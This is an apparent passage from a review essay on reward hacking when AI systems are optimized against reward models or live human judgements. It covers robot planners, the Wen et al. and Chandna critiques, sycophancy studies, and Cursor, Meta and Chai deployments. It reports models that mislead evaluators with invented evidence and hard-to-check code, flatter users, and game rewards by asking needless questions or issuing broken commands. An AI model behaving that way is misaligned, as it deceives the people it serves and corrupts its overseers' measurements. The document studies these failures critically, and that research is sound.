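For example, suppose a chatbot gives a preferred answer and a rejected answer a probability of 0.3 each, which leaves 0.4 for all other answers. DPO rewards an increase in the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. Training could lower the preferred answer to 0.15 and the rejected one to 0.03. The ratio would rise from one to five, which counts as progress, but the chatbot would give the preferred answer half as often. The probability of some other answer, which nobody has compared with anything, would rise to 0.82. A live judge would help by looking at those other answers, which nobody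 is asked to do under DPO or with a fixed reward model.

Current reward models can make extreme errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark scored gibberish above good answers. Removing the reward model would prevent this kind of failure, because readers reject gibberish at a glance and an output has to look good to a person to exploit a live judge.

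### Robots that plan with learned scores

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compares learned scorers with a perfect one in simulated robots. Before each movement, a program generates 256 short plans by randomly changing the actions of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. A scorer rates each plan, the program averages the plans with more weight on the higher-scoring ones, and the robot makes the first movement of that average. In a gentle search all the plans have some influence, while in a hard search the top-scoring plan dominates.

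The scorers learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, using the Bradley–Terry model. Some comparisons came from crowd workers and some from a program that knew the true reward but made mistakes. Bakshi and Bose also compared 300 pairs from a drawer-opening task without knowing the true rewards. The perfect scorer used the true reward. The table shows the average true reward in each case.

| Task and training labels | Imitating policy without search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
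|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (2,000 crowd labels) | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping (2,000 crowd labels) | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer (500 synthetic labels) | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer (300 human labels) | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate (500 synthetic labels) | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Search exploited the scorer trained on 300 human labels faster than the others. Under hard search, the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs, while the imitating policy opened it every time without search. The order was reversed in the plate task, where hard search reached 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. In a window-opening task, hard search improved results with every number of labels tested.

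The perfect scorer's reward dropped only in hopping, from 575 to 396, as the search got harder. Each plan covered 20 steps, so the scorer missed later falls. A person with perfect judgement could make the same mistake if they saw only short clips.

### Why accurate labels gave a poor scorer

The failure with the drawer is surprising because the human labels were very accurate. When the labellers expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, compared with 86–88% for the synthetic labels. The scorer trained on the human labels also had the highest accuracy on comparisons held back from training, at 97%.

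The trouble seems to come from 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 pairs at random. But when they left out the 55 close pairs and put the rest in their true order, the drawer never opened. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so it needs the correct order of close pairs.

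A live judge would also struggle with these choices. When the two labellers compared the planner's own plans, they called about 70% of the pairs ties. But a person who can't see a difference can say so, and a tie doesn't steer the search toward either plan. A learned scorer gives each plan a slightly different number, and a hard search acts on those differences even if they are meaningless. Live judging would avoid that error but would be far too slow. At 256 plans per step, a 150-step attempt at the drawer involves 38,400 plans.

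Ordinary accuracy tests were a poor guide to how well a scorer would rate the planner's own plans. One scorer for the drawer task, trained on 500 synthetic labels, was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores on the planner's plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. The scorer for the hopping task looked much worse on the labelled data, with a per-step correlation of 0.08, but its correlation on the planner's plans was 0.66.

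Within each task, true reward closely followed a curve with the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula. In the running and hopping tasks, it rose and then fell. In the drawer and plate tasks, it fell from the start because the scorer ranked the plans too poorly to make up for the random changes the planner adds.

### When a model beats the person

Despite these failures, a surrogate is not always worse than live judging, because it can score far more candidates. If the 400 candidates in a session of 20 generations are independent and the user's ratings are normally distributed, the best candidate is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean.

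Now suppose a model screens 10,000 candidates. The best lies 3.85 standard deviations above the mean on the model's scale, but only r × 3.85 on the user's, where r is the correlation between the two. The model therefore wins if

r > 2.97 / 3.85 ≈ 0.77.

Noise in the person's ratings lowers this threshold. Suppose random noise makes up half the variance in a single rating. The highest-rated of 400 then owes its rating partly to luck, and lies only 2.97 / √2, or 2.10, standard deviations above the mean in the person's settled opinion. A model trained on many ratings can average out much of the noise. The table shows how closely its scores must correlate with the person's settled opinion to match 400 live judgements.

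| Candidates the model screens | Best candidate on the model's scale | Correlation needed, noiseless judge | Correlation needed, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

A noisy judge can also do a little better by rating fewer candidates several times each. Rating 100 candidates four times each takes the same 400 judgements as rating 400 candidates once, but raises the expected result from 2.10 to 2.24.

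A fair comparison also has to include the labels needed to train the model. At four seconds each, 400 judgements take 27 minutes and 10,000 take 11 hours. If the model needs 5,500 labels, as in the Atari experiments, the person could have judged 5,500 candidates directly instead and found one at about 3.70. To match that, a model that screens 10,000 candidates would need a correlation of 0.96. Training a model is worthwhile mainly when it screens many more candidates or is reused for many searches. With a million candidates, the required correlation falls to 0.76.

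All of these thresholds assume that the correlation holds among extreme candidates as well as ordinary ones. Bakshi and Bose work out what happens if it doesn't. Suppose a search keeps the top k of N candidates, and all you know about the scorer's errors is their standard deviation. The most you can guarantee is

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − (standard deviation of the errors) × √(N/k − 1).

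For the single best of 10,000, the square root is about 100 and the predicted gain is 3.85 of the scorer's standard deviations. A gain is guaranteed only if the errors have a standard deviation below 0.0385 on that scale, which means a correlation above 0.9993. If the search keeps the top fifth, the square root is only 2, and a correlation of 0.71 is enough to guarantee some gain. So when picking the best of 10,000, a correlation of 0.8 could be ample or nearly useless, depending on which candidates the model overrates.

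### Letting the model screen and the person choose

The person can still make the final decision. Suppose the model screens 10,000 candidates and passes its top 200 to the person, who picks the best. That leaves 200 of the 400 judgements for training the model. The table uses the same normal assumptions and a noiseless judge. For comparison, using all 400 judgements to rate candidates directly gives 2.97.

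| Correlation between model and person | Model picks the winner | Model picks 200 finalists, person picks the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.77 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Even a poor model can improve the result when it is used as a filter. A model with a correlation of 0.3 does much worse than live judging if it chooses alone, but it helps if it only selects the finalists. This arrangement is also fairly robust to reward hacking against the model. If half of the finalists were worthless and the model had greatly overrated them, the person could reject them and still choose among the other 100, which would lower the result by about 0.2 standard deviations.

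All the numbers in this table are on the person's scale, so they include the person's mistakes. If the model has learned to predict one of the person's biases, the finalists will also contain a lot of whatever triggers that bias.

The finalists' average rating is a better check on whether the model still works than the correlation between its scores and the person's ratings among finalists. That correlation will be low even if nothing has gone wrong, because the finalists' scores are all high and too close together to show much about which is best. With an overall correlation of 0.77, the expected correlation among the top 200 is only about 0.37. The model's scores for the finalists average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the person's ratings of them should average about 0.77 × 2.42, or 1.9, standard deviations above those of ordinary candidates. A much lower average would suggest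 that the search has started to exploit the model.

### Asking the person again during the search

An automated search can also consult the person at intervals. Machado and colleagues tried this with a program for breeding pictures. Its automatic scorer was a fixed formula, not a learned model. The formula used image compression to estimate how complex a picture would look, and favoured pictures close to the level of complexity the user wanted. When the program ran without the user, it tended to settle too early on similar pictures. It also couldn't handle colour, because the formula used only lightness.

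In one run of 20 generations, the user judged only the 5th, 11th and 17th. Machado and colleagues considered the result clearly better than the third generation of an ordinary interactive run, which takes the user the same effort, and comparable to the twentieth. The colours were also good, although only the user's three interventions selected for them. This worked as long as there weren't too many generations between the user's judgements. The evidence is example pictures and the researchers' own assessment, so it doesn't establish exactly how many generations are too many.

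Users in fully interactive runs often chose pictures just for being different from the rest, which kept the search from refining anything. They seemed less tempted to do this when they judged less often. If so, the automatic scorer helped correct a weakness in the users' judging, in addition to the users making up for its inability to detect colour.

In RLHF, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons on the current system's outputs, as Christiano and colleagues did to avoid the endless rallies in Pong. Bakshi and Bose measured the benefit with 500 synthetic labels for the drawer task. Hard search scored 504 when all the labels came from old data. It scored 834 when they trained a scorer on 250 labels, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 on the planner's attempts. When the planner also penalized plans on which five scorers disagreed, hard search reached 975, which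 beat the imitating policy and equalled the result with 2,000 labels from old data.

New labels can also show how far to trust the scorer. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own plans, checked how often the scorer agreed, and used the agreement rate to set how hard the planner searched. When the rankings came from the true reward, this kept 86–94% of the imitating policy's reward in the drawer and plate tasks. For the scorer trained on human labels, the rule turned the search off.

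A robot outside a simulation can't access the true reward, so a person would have to rank the pairs. When the labeller who had trained the scorer ranked them, the scorer looked better than it was, and the robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. When the other researcher ranked them, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened every time. Part of the problem was the many ties in the rankings, and a statistical correction for them raised the first labeller's result to ten out of ten. But correcting for ties cannot reveal a mistake that the scorer learned from the person checking it.

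## Experiments on people judging trained AI systems

Researchers need a separate measure of V, like the naming tests for police composites, to find mistakes that a reward model shares with the person who trained it. They can get one for many AI outputs, for example by checking whether an answer about a story is correct or whether a program passes its tests. Most of the experiments below optimized against a reward model or a rule instead of live human verdicts. They measure how well people judge optimized outputs, but give only indirect evidence about a search guided by live verdicts.

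### A misleading camera angle and a copying summarizer

One of the oldest cases is a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the robot placed its hand between the camera and the ball, so it seemed to be holding the ball in the video clips that evaluators judged. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This improved the judgement J without changing the learning method. The case is a simple example of the partial view that Lang and colleagues analysed.

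In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained an early OpenAI language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Raters chose the best of four summaries, and a reward model learned from 60,000 of these choices. The trained system became what the researchers call a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, copying the first three sentences of the text, to the trained system.

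Copying has an advantage, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the copying system's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a system trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, so the raters were partly doing what they were asked. But the researchers don't think this explains why raters preferred copied sentences to human summaries. They suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy.

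The raters in this experiment were unusually close to live judges, because they kept judging the system's latest outputs during training and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Fresh judgements keep a reward model matched to its raters' choices, including the choices they make by taking shortcuts. Live collection also made quality harder to control, since the system might already have trained on a careless worker's choices by the time the labelling company identified that worker. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the final comparisons came from the same pool of raters, so they show that the system learned to satisfy those raters, but not that the raters were right.

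### Answers that convinced people without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured human judges' errors before and after the model was trained, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had established the correct answers. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (an average of 34 tests).

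The researchers then hired people to judge the outputs without telling them which came from the trained version. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the questions. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Judges earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

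All the training runs used substitutes for live human judgment. In one question-answering run, the reward came from a model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. In another, it came from a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. In the programming run, a rule rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

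| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two-test rule | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. After the first run, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

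The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people.

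Evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models persuaded them. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's quotations and statistics were plausible, while the untrained model's evidence was sometimes nonsense. The trained model also argued consistently for the wrong answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the error.

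In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, though the model had never seen them. In one example, a trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the error.

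These results show that errors learned from a stand-in for human judgement can carry over to people. They don't show that direct human selection would have produced the same errors, though the programming run offers the best reason to think it might. The two-test rule's correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts, so the rule predicted one person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict would have. But a live judge also responds to things the rule ignored, such as a program being hard to follow, and might have steered the search away from tangled code early on.

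Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. When the models were wrong, they misled people far less often. On the question-answering task, their explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "unsure". The choice of reward therefore made a large difference to how misleading the models were, and training alone didn't make them so.

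### Whether the models could have been right

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem with the question-answering runs. During training, the code cut each passage to less than a tenth of the average passage length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the chatbot learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

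They then gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the reward model, switched to a newer chatbot that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the other changes but shortened and withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking didn't return, so the original result must also have depended on something else, such as the older chatbot.

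Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because people who judge AI outputs often lack the time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary training and didn't mention these restrictions. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the run with the task-specific reward model. For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off before the end, but they didn't retrain that model.

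The criticism changes the estimate of how easily ordinary training leads to wrong answers that people accept, but it doesn't change the human measurements. Evaluators who had the full passage still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. A chatbot that can find the right answer may gain more approval by giving it than by arguing well for a wrong one. If it can't find the right answer, it can gain more approval only by arguing better. The same would be true of a search with live judges, who can reward persuasion even when none of the candidates is correct.

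### How strongly people prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people can resist it. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired a reply that explained the mistake with one that agreed with it. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access.

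The workers usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. Sharma and colleagues expected the workers to judge more reliably than users would, because the workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and so had no pride to protect.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but the agreeing reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

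Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied inappropriate agreement with users in three large collections of human choices. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowd workers to judge replies as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, people judge replies to their own prompts. Community Alignment draws on people in five countries and is meant to capture differences in values. A language model graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its decisions about inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

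The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference for valid factual claims | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
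| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 overall, +4.1 | −2.3 |

A good reply agrees with a valid claim, so much of this preference isn't an error. The preference for agreement with invalid moral claims is more worrying, and it was far larger in Chatbot Arena than in any other collection. Perhaps people judge replies to their own claims less impartially. But the collections also differ in their questions, chatbots and instructions to judges, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

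### What repeated selection does with a weak preference

Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, compared with 52.5% in Community Alignment. An evolutionary search could magnify even these slight preferences, as it could with faces.

Suppose half the replies in a large population are agreeable. Replies compete in random pairs, and each winner passes its style on. If p is the share of agreeable replies and an agreeable reply beats a disagreeable one 58.8% of the time, then after one round

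new p = p + 0.176 × p × (1 − p).

The share rises from 50% to 86% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty, which is about as many as one person can judge. With the weaker preference in Community Alignment, it reaches only 73% after twenty. These figures assume that the preference stays constant and that nothing else about the replies matters. Under those assumptions, a search of ordinary length could turn a slight shared preference into a nearly uniform style, even if the judges rarely feel strongly about it.

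Stronger selection can also reverse the direction of the change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a system generates N replies and returns the one with the highest score. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of ordinary replies that score no higher. The probability of agreement then changes by

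N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)).

As N grows, U^(N−1) becomes tiny for all but the highest-scoring replies. The result therefore depends less on the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies and more on which kind gets the very highest scores.

For example, suppose half of a chatbot's replies correct the user, and a judge scores each of these 6 out of 10. The other half agree with the user. Of these, 90% score 4, and the other 10% are unusually persuasive and score 9. The judge prefers corrections on average, so picking the higher-scoring of two replies lowers the share that agree with the user from 50% to 30%. Picking the best of four lowers it to 23%, but the best of 16 raises it to 56%, and the best of 64 to 96%. A larger set is more likely to include one of the rare persuasive replies, which is the same reason larger sets did harm in Wahi's example of a rare defect. Shapira and colleagues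 take the score as given in this part of their analysis, so the result holds whether the score comes from a reward model or a live judge.

Sharma and colleagues instructed a chatbot to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each of a set of misconceptions, and used the Claude 2 reward model to select one reply to each. This lowered sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions the selected reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so for about half of these misconceptions the reward model selected a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available. No person could read 4,096 replies to each question, so a live judge would see fewer persuasive falsehoods and fewer good corrections.

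### Accuracy and approval in conversation

The people in these experiments judged finished replies, but a user in a conversation also reacts to how the chatbot treats them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and integrity.

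In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one chatbot that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version had to put accuracy before agreement, one version was mildly sycophantic, another was strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without such pressure, all four were about equally accurate on a test of general knowledge.

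Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they gave the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. They also found the objective version less respectful than each of the others. Selecting versions by these ratings would have removed the objective version first, even though it was the most accurate.

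However, the ratings didn't clearly favour extreme sycophancy. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default, which already agreed with users much of the time. Each version had only about 50 raters, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

It also can't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the accuracy tests used other questions. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the final drafts did not differ significantly in quality, as judged by a language model. Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

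### Length and confident tone

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that people also approved flawed answers that were assertive or long. One, by Kabir and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's answers to software questions with those from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers.

A search can also exploit a reward model's bias toward length without fooling people. Wen and colleagues describe a chatbot that was trained on a model of users' upvotes and produced longer, lower-quality answers, which they class as reward hacking that doesn't mislead human evaluators. Removing the reward model could help if people recognize the extra text as padding, but not if they take it as a sign of effort. To find out which they do, an experiment would have to vary length and correctness separately, showing judges short and long versions of both the right answer and the wrong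 one. The same design would also work for testing the effect of a confident tone.

### What helped the judges

More time can help judges on some tasks. The correct answers in Wen's question-answering task came from people who could read for as long as they liked. With three minutes, a single evaluator disagreed with those answers more than 40% of the time, even before the model had trained. The untimed groups also combined several people's verdicts, so time doesn't account for the whole difference. Still, people could answer the questions, and an organization could reduce judge error by paying for slower judgements. In a live search, slower judgements would mean fewer candidates or fewer generations.

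Training raised the programming evaluators' error rate by 14 points, from 31%, even though they could run code. This was partly because the model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests. The evaluators' initial error rate was lower than on the questions, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to credit the tools. When judges use a tool predictably, training can teach the model to pass the checks they usually run. Harder or more varied tests would have caught more of the wrong programs, since the full set of tests did catch them.

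Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators but didn't compare different levels of expertise. They kept 35 of the 45 readers and 10 of the 20 programmers they first hired, dropping readers who did very badly or blindly agreed with the model, and programmers who cheated or were careless. The rise in errors therefore occurred among the better judges. Even experts may need an AI system's help to find mistakes when a task is at the limit of what they can do, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

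Debate is one way to provide that help. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides between them. Each system can win by exposing the other's errors, so persuasive skill can work in favour of the truth. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) supports this. Khan's judges couldn't read the whole story, but they could use a tool to check whether a quotation came from it. Wen's evaluators had the passage but little time to search it, and no opposing argument to alert them to invented quotations. These differences may explain why persuasive models helped Khan's judges but misled Wen's evaluators.

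The form of the debate seems to matter too. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of only two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts.

In these experiments, people judged debates between AI systems that were not being continuously retrained on their verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate during training and finds that it makes a model exploit a weaker judge less. That judge was another AI model, so we can't infer from this result whether debate would protect a human judge whose verdicts drive the training.

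## Products trained or selected on live user responses

Unlike the judges in those experiments, who knew they were judging, people who use a product are mostly just working or chatting. They accept a suggestion, rewrite it, add an emoji or close the window, and the company converts that behaviour into a score.

A product can collect far more responses from its users than an experiment can collect from raters. Tab, which suggests code as people type in the programming tool Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*. DarwinTunes collected about 50,000 ratings from listeners in its whole experiment. Fatigue therefore hardly limits a search that learns from a product's users, but recording error (R − J) matters much more than it did when people rated each candidate.

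RLinf, a project that builds training software, copied Tab's method and shows how feedback can be recorded wrongly even without a reward model. The system records an acceptance if the programmer presses the Tab key within 10 seconds and a rejection otherwise, so someone who spends 11 seconds checking a good suggestion is counted as rejecting it. RLinf didn't have enough users to train this way, so it used a language model's scores instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the language model that supplied the rewards also supplied the test scores, so we can't tell whether programmers would have accepted more suggestions.

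### Two exploits in a coding assistant

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described training the company's assistant, Composer, on its sessions with real users. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained, so the rewards reflect its current behaviour. Before releasing a new version, the team runs a set of coding tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.

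Jackson and colleagues measured the results with an A/B test, which assigns users to different versions and compares what they do. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also responded 10.3% faster. They give no margins of error for these figures.

The training also produced two exploits. In one, the model issued broken commands, which the system discarded instead of scoring. The model was never trained on these commands, but it probably learned to issue them because training lowered the probability of valid attempts that earned bad scores. Since probabilities must add up to one, other responses, including broken commands, became more likely. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

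In the other exploit, the assistant avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Suppose an edit earns one point if the user keeps it and loses one if the user rejects it, while a question earns zero. The assistant then does better by asking whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the user's request was clear. A quirk in Cursor's actual formula meant the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if the company hadn't discovered the problem through monitoring and changed the formula.

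Both exploits took advantage of how behaviour was converted into reward, not of mistakes by users. The same kind of error could affect the A/B test. Suppose an assistant attempts 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which they keep 40%. Users keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the assistant asks questions instead of attempting the hard edits, users keep 72 of 80. The rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users end up with eight fewer useful edits. If Cursor measures persistence as a share of edits made, it also needs to track the number of edits.

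### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do are "less forgiving". They are also right that raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but both exploits occurred because it didn't.

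The exploits give the argument only limited support. The excessive questions were found through monitoring rather than complaints, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken commands. A user sees only their own sessions, where a broken command looks like an ordinary bug and a question may look like sensible caution. The company can see either one becoming more common across thousands of sessions. Live use helps mainly by producing a lot of data, and only if someone tracks the right total.

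Users also can't object to faults they don't see. If the assistant writes code with a subtle security flaw, the user may keep it and not complain, which improves both A/B measures that depend on users. Wen's evaluators accepted many wrong programs, and a busy programmer may check less carefully than they did. Better recording wouldn't solve this, because the user's judgement itself is wrong. Testing the code could catch some of these faults.

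Jackson and colleagues expect assistants to work on longer tasks, with users then giving less frequent but clearer feedback because they will judge a finished result. This change should reduce some recording errors, but it also gives users more work to check at once, which could increase judge error.

### Hearts and longer conversations

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, Han and colleagues compared three versions of the Meta chatbot that began saying "Bye! Sending Love!" The versions were trained with different weights on predicted heart emojis. A separate reward model, trained on the preferences of paid annotators, scored helpfulness.

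| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Real users gave the chatbot more hearts, so it wasn't just exploiting flaws in the reward model. The reward model was also good at comparing versions, as its average score across ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But people often use a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training directly on users' hearts would have rewarded goodbyes too.

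However, the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. If they remained twice as likely to earn a heart, their 2.1-percentage-point increase would raise hearts by about 2%, not 28%. The chatbot had also become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Some of that increase may be a real improvement for people who want cheerful company.

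Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading conversations, including one in which the chatbot kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. They limited the problem by giving hearts less weight. With a weight of 0.1, "bye" was still more common than before, but they didn't see it repeated like this.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In one version, the researchers trained a model to predict whether the user would send another message. The chatbot wrote several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted chance of getting a response. Across the experiments, the best systems lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased retention, the share of users who came back,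 by more than 30%.

This rule treats the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even when it gave the user exactly what they wanted. A friendly goodbye would score badly, though a user who felt the same about it might give it a heart at Meta. Whether this is an error depends on the target. Conversation length comes close to measuring V if Chai wants people to keep chatting. But if V is how much the conversations benefit people, neither longer chats nor higher retention shows an improvement.

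Live user behaviour can still expose a reward model's mistakes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta system for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training relied mainly on a reward model built from annotators' preferences. After the public launch, the researchers A/B tested eight new versions for a week each, and seven increased engagement.

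Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and use among active users fell by 2.9%. In this case users' behaviour did reveal the hack, because it measured the target directly, while the reward model only predicted it. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models, or a preference rate above 65%, as a warning.

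The researchers also decided not to use predicted user reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, which made long answers look better than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Positive reactions were more frequent for some activities than others, so a model could predict them by recognizing, say, a romantic role-play without assessing the reply. The researchers used predictions of a thumbs-up and of continued conversation only to help choose training examples.

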